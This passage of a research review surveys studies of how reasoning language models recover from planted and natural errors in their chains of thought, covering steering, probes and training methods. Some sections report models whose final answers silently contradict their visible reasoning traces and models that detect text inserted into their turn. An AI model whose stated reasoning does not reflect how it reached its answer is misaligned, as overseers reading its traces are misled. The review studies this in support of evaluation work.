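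The researchers then inserted the same texts into the traces. Accuracy fell for all four kinds, by up to 92% of its original level. Irrelevant text was among the easiest to identify but also among the most damaging, so models that could recognise a fault when asked did not necessarily recover from it.

Larger models sometimes recovered less well than smaller ones. When the researchers inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant text, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 failures from the 70-billion-parameter model. In 28 of the 30, the model carried on with the wrong topic. In 29, it stopped to re-examine its work, but it checked details within the wrong problem and never returned to the right one.

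An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect text and full-length misdirecting text, but accuracy still reached at most about half its level without inserted text.

### Changing a single step

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, obtained much more favourable results. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each model's own correct trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, altered it in one of seven ways, and had the model write eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were right.

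The second column below gives the median change in trace length across the nine models, excluding the inserted text. The third shows how much the share of logic problems with a correct majority rose when the researchers added "Wait" after the alteration. The range covers the five positions.

| Alteration | Change in length | Gain from "Wait", points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | 0 to 0.6 |
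| Paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37% | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Random characters | +18% | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +158% | 1.4 to 3.2 |
| Wrong step | +16% | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Start of an unrelated trace | +35% | 6.6 to 20.5 |

The models usually recovered, whatever the alteration, and larger models did so more reliably. After one wrong step in a logic problem, eight of the nine models were right at least 94% of the time, and the smallest was right 63% of the time. The researchers also planted five wrong steps in a row, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. Two models with 32 billion parameters stayed above 99%, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 94% to 85%, and the smallest fell to 46%.

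In mathematics, the paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it was not meant to contain an error. It removed many expressions of doubt, such as "let me check that", which made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces but only 7% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in this more confident style, with expressions of doubt in 8% of their sentences, and usually stopped sooner. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover. This is plausible, but lost content may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. The paraphrase changed far more text than the other alterations, and a language model judged that 7 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases were not equivalent to the originals. In science and logic, inserted noise did the most harm.

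Early alterations did more damage than late ones, perhaps because a trace cut late already contains the answer. In Kang and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B stated its first candidate answer about 70% of the way through its traces on average, so a model interrupted at 90% could often succeed by repeating an answer it had already reached.

Models usually needed little extra text to recover from a wrong step, but a Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of the typical trace. The averages that von Recum and colleagues report are higher than these medians, largely because of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which wrote about five times as much text after almost any alteration. It did so even when the altered step was correct, so most of the increase did not come from repairing an error.

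### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested R1-Distill models, so newer models cannot be the main reason for the difference. Both also inserted unrelated reasoning, so the type of error does not fully explain it either. The position and amount of altered text are more likely causes. Yang and colleagues inserted text at the start of the trace, and it could be a complete solution with a final answer. In the later study, the models had written at least a tenth of a correct trace before the alteration, which gave them something to return to, and most alterations affected only one step.

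The results for unrelated traces fit this explanation. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated trace improved results by 20.5 points when the interruption came 10% of the way through the reasoning, but by less than 7 points at 70% and 90%. The choice of problems also matters, because von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model could solve.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer or because it fails to use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the claim that the answer is 3. In the other, the claim appears at the start of the model's own response.

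Let A(user) be the model's accuracy when the error is in the user's message, and A(model) its accuracy when the error is in its own response. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

1 − A(model)/A(user).

For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 65.2% of school word problems when the error was the user's, but only 1.9% when it was in the model's own response. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

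Across 14 open non-reasoning models and three test sets, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's response reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table gives average accuracy for the 14 models.

| Test set | Error in user's message | Error in model's response | Model's response plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
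| Flawed solutions from OpenAI's step-labelled data | 62% | 20% | 50% |

These models could evidently correct many errors that they normally left alone, but it is less clear why they left them alone. A model may stop because its own response already looks finished, whereas a user's message calls for a new response. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of the error's position in the conversation. "Wait" makes stopping less likely, which could account for much of its benefit.

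The figures for "Wait" also leave out any spoiling of right answers, because every answer in the benchmark was wrong.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they corrected errors in their own responses more often than errors in the user's message. But a small blind spot doesn't mean a model corrects errors well, because it only compares the two conditions. On the problems from OpenAI's data, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 0.5% but was right only 49% of the time in either condition.

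Tsui attributes the difference between the two kinds of model to their training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. The training data may also explain why adding "Wait" helped Tsui's models a lot but had little effect after a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' test. Reasoning models often write such words without help, and most of the models in that test were already recovering.

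Newer models are also better at finding errors when asked. When von Recum and colleagues repeated Tyen and colleagues' test on BIG-Bench Mistake, o3 found the first wrong step in 64% to 92% of traces, depending on the task. GPT-4 had found it in 17% to 62%.

### Recovery before reinforcement learning

Some ability to recover from planted errors appears before any reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints, or copies saved during pretraining, of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers prepared reasoning that led to a wrong answer for six test sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, mostly by having a stronger model alter a correct solution. They added "Wait," and let each checkpoint continue.

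The model answered at least one problem correctly in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining (average correlation 0.76). Later checkpoints did better even without "Wait,", though in that case they recovered mainly without mentioning the error. These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning creates self-correction from nothing, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning improves it.

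Requiring only one success in a whole test set is a lenient standard, and it makes the comparison with the models' own errors misleading. When the checkpoints were given wrong solutions they had written themselves, 154 of the 240 combinations showed at least one recovery. But one set of school word problems provided 8,223 planted errors and only 50 to 113 of the models' own, depending on model size. A model that recovered on average once in every thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in 8,223 attempts, but would have only an 11% chance of doing so in 113.

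The own-error problems were also harder. The researchers kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size got wrong, to compare checkpoints on the same questions. The fall from 231 to 154 is therefore weak evidence that a model's own errors are harder to correct.

### Right answers without a correction

A right answer after a planted error does not prove that the model corrected it. In the theatre example, the model might read "17 × 24 = 398 seats", then write "408 − 58 = 350" without comment and finish correctly. A test that checks only final answers would count this as a recovery.

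Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a model can ignore a planted mistake without comment in most cases. They altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a non-reasoning model, and used a language model to classify the continuations. On school word problems, 94.5% of continuations ignored the altered step without comment, 1.6% explicitly corrected it and 3.9% followed it to a wrong answer. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed the error.

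Whether a continuation is classed as correcting an error or silently ignoring it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions, and among continuations that did not follow the error, the share classed as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed with each other much more closely, and they classed many of the judge's "corrections" as silent. The count of continuations that followed the error is more dependable, because it was the same under all four sets of instructions.

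That count depended heavily on the difficulty of the problem. The model followed the error 3.9% of the time when the researchers changed numbers in school word problems, and 64.5% of the time when they changed numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic. Tests that plant errors in easy problems can therefore greatly overstate how often models recover on hard ones.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that helps distinguish repairing a mistake from solving the problem again. The test hides the question, so the model has to answer from the faulty trace alone and can't start over from the original problem.

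### Planted errors can look foreign

A model may check a planted step more carefully than its own steps because it would not have written the planted one. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models predict the next token more confidently when the preceding text is their own than when another model wrote it. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, reported that some frontier models can sometimes tell that text placed in their turn is not theirs.

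Unfamiliar text can prompt a model to check it even when it is correct. In one example, von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B responded "Wait, actually, that's correct" before going on. Expressions of doubt also became more common after these correct steps, though the increase was smaller than after noise or errors. If unfamiliarity triggers the check, a planted-error test will overestimate how often a model catches mistakes written in its own style.

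This effect has limits. Yang and colleagues' largest models followed irrelevant text that should have looked very unusual. Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue one another's altered traces. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it continued the smallest model's trace and on 99% when it continued its own. Robustness depended much more on the ability of the model continuing the trace than on which model had written the earlier text.

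### A model's own errors have causes

A planted error also doesn't come from a weakness in the model. If researchers insert 398 into the trace of a model that can multiply 17 by 24, the model only has to multiply again to get 408. If the model produced 398 itself, it may have a weakness that leads it to 398 again.

Selection alone can make a model look much better at correcting planted errors than its own. Suppose a model performs 1,000 multiplications and gets wrong 1% of the 900 easy ones and 60% of the 100 hard ones, so 60 of its 69 errors are on hard ones. It then checks by multiplying again, with the same chances of error. The second calculation is right 93% of the time for errors planted at random among the 1,000 multiplications, but only 48% of the time for the model's own errors, because those are mostly on hard problems. Many planted-error tests widen the gap further by keeping only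 problems that the model has already solved.

Tsui's results show a difference in this direction. The table compares errors that a different model made, taken from OpenAI's step-labelled data, with errors that each model had itself made and left uncorrected. Both kinds appeared in the user's message. The last column excludes two sets of very hard competition problems.

| Model | Another model's errors corrected | Own errors corrected | Own errors corrected, easier problems |
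|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 65.8% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

The problems differed, and the last two columns left out any errors the models had already corrected, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the cause of the error. It does show why the 64.5% blind spot should not be read as a rate for ordinary use, which Tsui also points out.

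Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared planted and natural errors under more similar conditions. They trained small models to correct planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku, then tested them on traces cut off immediately after the first error. That error was either planted or had arisen naturally in a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones.

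The planted multiplication errors closely resembled the natural ones. For at least 95% of the natural errors checked, the program that planted errors produced the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. The planted errors' unfamiliarity therefore cannot explain most of the difference in multiplication. But the models had trained on planted errors, which probably made the difference larger than it would be without that training.

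As with the desktop agents, knowing where an error was often wasn't enough. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open non-reasoning models solved fewer than 40% of problems when they had this information.

Reasoning models seem to recover better than ordinary instruction-following models from both planted and natural errors, at least in some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two kinds of model on traces in which the researchers detected at least one failure. On MATH-500, the reasoning models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of these traces, compared with 17.8% for the instruction-following models. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, the rates were about equal, at 45.9% and 47.5% respectively. All four rates are far below the 94% or more that most models achieved after a single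 planted error in von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, although the models and problems were different.

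## What happens inside a model when it detects its own mistake

The experiments so far examined the text that models wrote. Researchers can also read the numbers a model computes as it writes, and change them to see how the text changes. This lets them test what causes backtracking, which they could not determine by comparing ordinary traces.

### How steering works

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next token. Researchers look for a *direction* in these numbers, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases that accompanies some behaviour. The usual method is to average the activations at moments when the behaviour is about to occur and subtract the average at other moments.

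Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) just before backtracking and (1, 2) elsewhere. The direction v would be (2, −1). Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

With α = 0.5, activations of (1, 2) become (2, 1.5), which is closer to the pattern that precedes backtracking. A negative α moves them the other way. The prompt and the model's parameters stay the same, so any reliable change in the output comes from the altered activations.

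### A direction that exists before reasoning training

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to R1-Distill-Llama-8B and to Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek-AI made it. GPT-4o marked the backtracking in 300 of the reasoning model's traces. The researchers took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They calculated one direction from the reasoning model's activations and another from the base model's activations as it read the same traces. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

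Adding either direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but did not have this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something that reasoning training later connected to backtracking. This fits the earlier finding that some ability to recover appears during pretraining.

The base model's direction gave no significant boost to "wait" or "but" when converted directly into token probabilities, so it did not work simply by making "wait" more probable. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but much less than the direction did.

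The experiment covered only one reasoning model. Because it counted words, it shows what can start backtracking but not what makes it succeed. The direction was also present in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes absent where the model did backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals involved.

### Confidence and the decision to backtrack

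Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested whether steering helps models correct their answers. They studied the points at which three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer and then either stopped or kept reasoning. The models rarely changed their answers, as in the earlier counts of natural backtracking. In 84% to 89% of traces, they repeated a single answer several times.

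Each time the model proposed an answer, the researchers inserted "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probability of each digit. They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence proposals from those for high-confidence ones to get a confidence direction. Subtracting this direction from the activations at a single token raised the probability of a next word such as "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points.

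Another direction, calculated from the decision to stop or continue, controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction, but it barely changed the confidence the models stated. The confidence direction therefore seems to capture something broader than the choice of the next word.

The researchers next steered every token after a proposal. They tested wrong proposals for questions the model had answered correctly at another point, and right proposals for questions it had also got wrong. The table combines the counts for the three models, using the steering strengths that worked best for each.

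| Steering | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 of 744 (16%) | 58 of 652 (9%) |
| Towards lower confidence | 136 of 744 (18%) | 73 of 652 (11%) |
| Towards higher confidence | 97 of 744 (13%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

Lower confidence produced 15 more corrections and 15 more spoiled answers, while higher confidence reduced both. Chance may explain part of these differences, because they are small and the 744 continuations came from only 186 proposals.

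Net accuracy hardly changed across all the proposals tested. Lowering confidence changed it by +0.2, −0.7 and −1.2 points in the three models, and raising confidence changed it by −0.6, −0.6 and 0. After proposals in the middle of a trace, lowering confidence added about 2,500 tokens on average, and raising it removed about 1,300. Making these models backtrack more therefore produced much more text with almost no gain in accuracy. Doubling the strength of the steering towards low confidence cut Qwen 3's accuracy by 41 points and made its responses far longer.

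Doubt may be more useful early in a trace. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence slightly from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When they waited to raise it until the model had written 5,000 tokens, traces became only 3% to 10% shorter, but accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of its original level. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that many useful repairs happen before a model first states an answer.

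### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can also correct an error without visible backtracking. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* tested this by inserting arithmetic errors at the start of traces for GSM8K and MATH500 problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. GPT-5 wrote an opening that included "3 + 4 = 6", and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from there.

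The model carried the error through its trace and concluded that Janet earns 20 dollars. After the trace ended, it wrote a solution for the user in which it calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right answer, 18 dollars, without mentioning the mistake.

The three R1-Distill models did this on 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems and 41% to 58% of the MATH500 problems. They corrected the error within the trace on fewer than 6% of the GSM8K problems, but Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of the GSM8K errors and 82% of the MATH500 errors in its trace.

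The researchers call this hidden self-correction and attribute it to an internal ability to detect errors. They considered whether the models could also have memorised the answers, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again. The table shows how often a wrong trace led to a right answer on the original GSM8K test and three variations.

| Model | Original test | New numbers and names | Question hidden | Trace ended right after the error |
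|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 69% | 41% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77% | 71% | 62% | 78% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74% | 72% | 67% | 80% |

The results on new problems make memorisation an unlikely explanation. The evidence that the models aren't solving the problem again is weaker. Hiding the question stops a model from rereading it, but the trace still contains "3 + 4 = 6", so the model can redo the addition from those numbers. The models could also do most of the solving in the final answer. The last column shows that they usually got it right when the trace ended right after the error and they had to complete the solution there.

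A simpler explanation is therefore possible. The model writes a new worked solution after its trace, and it could get an easy calculation right the second time without having detected the mistake. The correction is also not fully hidden, because the right sum appears in the final answer.

Models silently corrected their own errors much less often than planted ones. When no errors were planted, they gave the right answer after between 5% and 11% of the GSM8K traces that reached a wrong conclusion. The researchers infer that models rarely use their critique ability on ordinary traces. But the low rate could also come from the selection effect described earlier, since a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard.

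### What silent correction means for judging a trace

Suppose the theatre trace ended at 1,020 euros, but the answer below it calculated 17 × 24 = 408 and gave 1,050. Someone who read only the trace would record a failure, while a program that checked only the answer would record a success. Neither would describe the recovery well, because the model repaired the calculation and continued correctly, but nothing in the text shows that it noticed or located the mistake.

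In planted-error tests that score only the final answer, part of a high recovery rate may therefore come from a new solution written after the trace. Silent correction also matters to anyone who reads traces to check how a model reached its answer. In the duck example, the answer rests on a sum that contradicts the trace, so a reader would learn little about the final answer by checking the trace.

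### Strengthening the critique direction

To find a direction linked to silent correction, the researchers compared two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K questions. Both gave the right answer, but one followed a correct trace and the other a trace with a planted error. They averaged the activations over the final answer and took the difference, which they named the critique vector. When they converted the vector into words, it most strongly favoured words including "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B and "Wait" and "however" for the 32-billion-parameter model.

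The two sets of runs also differed in whether the trace contained an error, so the direction might have reflected only that difference. To check, the researchers used only runs with planted errors and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish those that recovered from those that did not. It scored 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the presence of an error can't be the whole explanation. But only the recovered runs had a final answer that contradicted the trace, so the probe may have detected the contradiction after it arose rather than the process that produced it.

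Steering gives stronger evidence of causation. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding the direction raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The R1-Distill models showed the same pattern. Adding "Wait" also helped, and steering on top of that helped further.

The critique direction also affected how well the models found errors in solutions they hadn't written. On ProcessBench, adding it raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The critique direction sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions.

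The benefit was small on ordinary problems. Across four models and four test sets, adding the direction raised accuracy in 7 of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in 7 and lowered it in 2. One of the larger gains, from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, is hard to interpret because the same model scored 96% on GSM8K elsewhere in the paper. The researchers suggest that a direction derived from simple arithmetic mistakes may not help with harder problems where the model lacks the knowledge to solve them.

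### A spectral account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot that Tsui measured. They treat an error as a small change in the activations and ask whether that change grows or shrinks as the model generates text.

Let Jₜ be the matrix that describes how a small change in the activations at one step affects those at the next. Over T steps, the combined effect is

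F = J_T … J₂J₁.

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When F is applied repeatedly, every small change eventually dies out if ρ is below 1, but some changes grow if ρ is above 1. For example, if F is a single number, ten applications leave 11% of the change when F is 0.8 and make it about 14 times larger when F is 1.3.

That much is standard linear algebra, but the paper's main theorem also states that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. The proof treats an error that persists as one the model cannot detect, and an error that fades as one it can detect and revise. Neither step follows from the algebra. An error that fades might even be harder to detect, because less of it remains in the activations.

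Another theorem concerns words such as "Wait". It states that such a word triggers correction if κ, a measure of how much it changes the activations, exceeds

(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The calculation in the proof gives the opposite condition, that κ must be *below* this value. The threshold also fails when ρ is 1 or more, which is where the paper's main theorem places the blind spot. In that range the threshold is zero or negative, so any word that changes the activations would pass, and the paper itself calls it vacuous. To explain why "Wait" works, the paper uses ρ = 0.95, where the main theorem predicts no blind spot.

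The measurements are more informative than the proofs. Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary instruction-following models, which had blind spots of 64% and 62%. For two reasoning models, the estimates were 0.81 and 0.74, and the blind spots were 10% and 7%. This matches the predicted pattern, but the two pairs also differ in training, which could affect both ρ and the blind spot. The reported prediction error of 3.2% comes from a line fitted to the data, because the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not its size.

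The results are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for the four models without intervention, but their individual rates average 36%. The spectral account is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that needs independent testing.

### What steering shows about cause

A model's activations can contain information about an error without the model using that information. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from activations whether a trace was correct. It scored 0.95 on the same scale as the probe above. Yet the models' own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

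Four methods of using this signal to fix the errors failed: steering the activations, using the probe to choose among several attempts, asking the models to correct themselves, and replacing activations with those from other runs. The last made the output incoherent. The probe already scored 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before many of the errors could have occurred, so it may partly have measured how hard the problem was for the model.

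These failures may be compatible with the success of the critique direction. Most of the planted errors were in simple sums that the models could do correctly, so a push towards checking was often enough. That push cannot supply a method or fact the model lacks, which would explain why it helped so little on ordinary problems.

Cheng and colleagues note that their steering results show that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. They also found traces that ended with remarks such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X", which suggests that a model can stop without being confident.

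A stronger test would suppress a direction just before a model repairs its own mistake, then check whether the repair disappears while other abilities remain intact. The confidence experiment came closest to this test. Raising confidence after a wrong answer lowered the correction rate only from 16% to 13%, so most corrections did not depend on low confidence, at least at the strengths tested. None of these experiments separated the activity involved in noticing a mistake from the activity involved in locating or repairing it.

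## Teaching recovery with written examples

Steering changes a model's behaviour only while someone alters its activations. To change the model itself, developers can train it on traces that contain a mistake followed by its correction. Choosing traces that contain corrections did not help in Kang and colleagues' experiment. The methods below control more closely where the mistake comes from and which tokens the model learns to write. Their results vary widely, and some gains seem to come from the model making fewer mistakes rather than correcting more of them.

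### Masking the wrong step

With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training on the theatre trace would teach the model to write 17 × 24 = 398 as well as to correct it. Loss masking is meant to prevent this. The quantity that training minimizes becomes

L = −Σ mₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for tokens in the wrong steps and 1 for all others. A masked token adds nothing to the loss, but the model still reads it when predicting later tokens. With lines 1 to 3 masked, the model learns to write lines 4 to 7 when 398 is in view, without learning to write 398 itself.

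*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to train a model to answer, criticise its answer and revise it in a single response. The method masks wrong first answers. When the first answer is right, the example ends after the critique, so the model also learns when not to revise.

Masking modestly improved programming agents. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on about 18,000 records of a larger model working on software bugs. They masked each response that issued a command that produced an error message, except when the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. Masking raised the share of issues resolved on a benchmark of real software issues from 40.2% to 42.2% for the smaller model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for the larger one.

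### Retry data in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, included mistakes and corrections in the pretraining data. They trained models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems, in which each sentence of a solution calculates one quantity from others. Arithmetic modulo 23 kept the numbers small. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity before they had calculated everything it depended on. In the theatre problem, this would mean starting on the earnings before working out how many seats were left.

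The training data imitated this mistake. Before each sentence of a solution, a program sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a special token meaning "go back". The probability of an insertion is called the retry rate. The program could insert several of these false starts in a row, so at a retry rate r, the expected number before each correct sentence is r/(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.2 and 1 when r is 0.5.

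Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models trained with a higher retry rate saw fewer problems. The last two columns below cover problems in one format that needed 23 operations, while training problems of that kind needed at most 15.

| Retry rate | Average accuracy | Average, mistakes masked | 23 operations | 23 operations, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – | 77.7% | – |
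| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Accuracy rose with the number of mistakes in the data, and masking the mistakes made almost no difference on average. Training on so many mistakes did not lead the model to make more of them, because at a retry rate of 0.2 a correct continuation is still four times as likely as a false start, and the false starts are spread over many different quantities. A model that mostly outputs the most probable tokens will therefore usually continue correctly. Models trained at this rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on the long problems.

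Ye and colleagues also tried a kind of retry data that was easier to produce, in which the "mistake" was a quantity taken from a later sentence of the same solution. Some of these quantities could already be calculated, so retracting them corrected nothing. At a retry rate of 0.1, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly higher than with real mistakes. The benefit therefore did not depend on every mistake being real, and some of it may have come from learning the right order of steps. At a rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.6%, perhaps because the model had learned to reject too many sound steps.

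*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that these models were small, with 124 million parameters.

### Why later fine-tuning did worse

Ye and colleagues then used retry data to fine-tune models that had been pretrained on flawless solutions. They mainly used LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The table shows average accuracy at a retry rate of 0.2.

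| Training | Mistakes not masked | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless solutions only | 91.8% | – |
| Then LoRA, fewest added parameters | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Then LoRA, best setting | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| Then fine-tuning of all parameters | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

They concluded that developers should add mistakes and corrections during pretraining, and they strongly discouraged teaching correction by fine-tuning. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Fine-tuning all the parameters took as many tokens as the original pretraining, but it worked about as well as pretraining on retry data for the same total number of tokens. How much the training could change the model seems to have mattered more than when it took place. Masking the mistakes also mattered much more with LoRA, where leaving them unmasked lowered the score by 5 points with the fewest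 added parameters.

Tsui got a much larger effect from LoRA. He fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot for errors in its own response shrank by 76%. On school word problems, accuracy after such an error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, which accounts for most of the reduction in the blind spot on those problems. The rest came from a drop in accuracy, from 65.2% to 55.6%, when the same error was in the user's message. Without that drop, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

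More than 98% of those traces were not mathematical, so they could not have taught the model much about solving word problems. Tsui proposes that the traces activated an ability the model already had. This would also explain why LoRA helped so little in Ye and colleagues' experiments, where the models had seen only flawless solutions and had no such ability to activate.

### Planting errors in multiplication and Sudoku

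When Wu and colleagues compared planted and natural errors, they also tested whether such fine-tuning raises accuracy. They used three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In 80% of the training traces, every step was correct. The rest contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers had first studied the mistakes that trained models made, and they planted similar ones, such as a forgotten carry in an addition. They masked the wrong steps.

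This raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points compared with training on flawless traces. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 gained about 10 points and gemma-3 gained nothing.

The gap between planted and natural errors described earlier partly explains this. After training on flawless traces, Qwen2.5 already solved 92% of the multiplication problems. Correcting 40% of its remaining errors, the rate it achieved in the separate test on natural errors, would add only about 3 points. Its Sudoku result is harder to explain. It detected only 8% of natural errors in Sudoku, so immediate corrections could not have added 10 points even if every solution had contained a mistake. Either the model detected many mistakes several steps later, which the test did not count, or it made fewer mistakes.

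In multiplication, Qwen2.5 flagged 38% of natural errors without correcting them. Wu and colleagues say that in these cases the model almost always repeated the same wrong step, but their own count is lower. Exact repeats made up 25% of the failures to correct, or about 15% of all errors, so they can account for at most two in five of the flagged but uncorrected errors.

Neither sampling more randomly nor giving the correction more weight in training made much difference for Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned one procedure for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

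### What could reconcile the two results

Mistakes are easier to repair in some tasks than in others. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the model goes back after naming a quantity but before calculating anything, so no wrong number enters the solution and the model only has to pick a different quantity. A model that has multiplied wrongly must redo the calculation it just got wrong, with the wrong result still in its context.

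The source of the errors also matters. Wu and colleagues planted realistic errors in random places, so many were in calculations the models could easily do, unlike the models' own errors. SCoRe's developers found a similar mismatch when they compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues also planted errors at random, but their models' own mistakes were easier to spot once written. Even in models trained only on flawless solutions, a probe detected about 60% of these mistakes as soon as the model named the wrong quantity.

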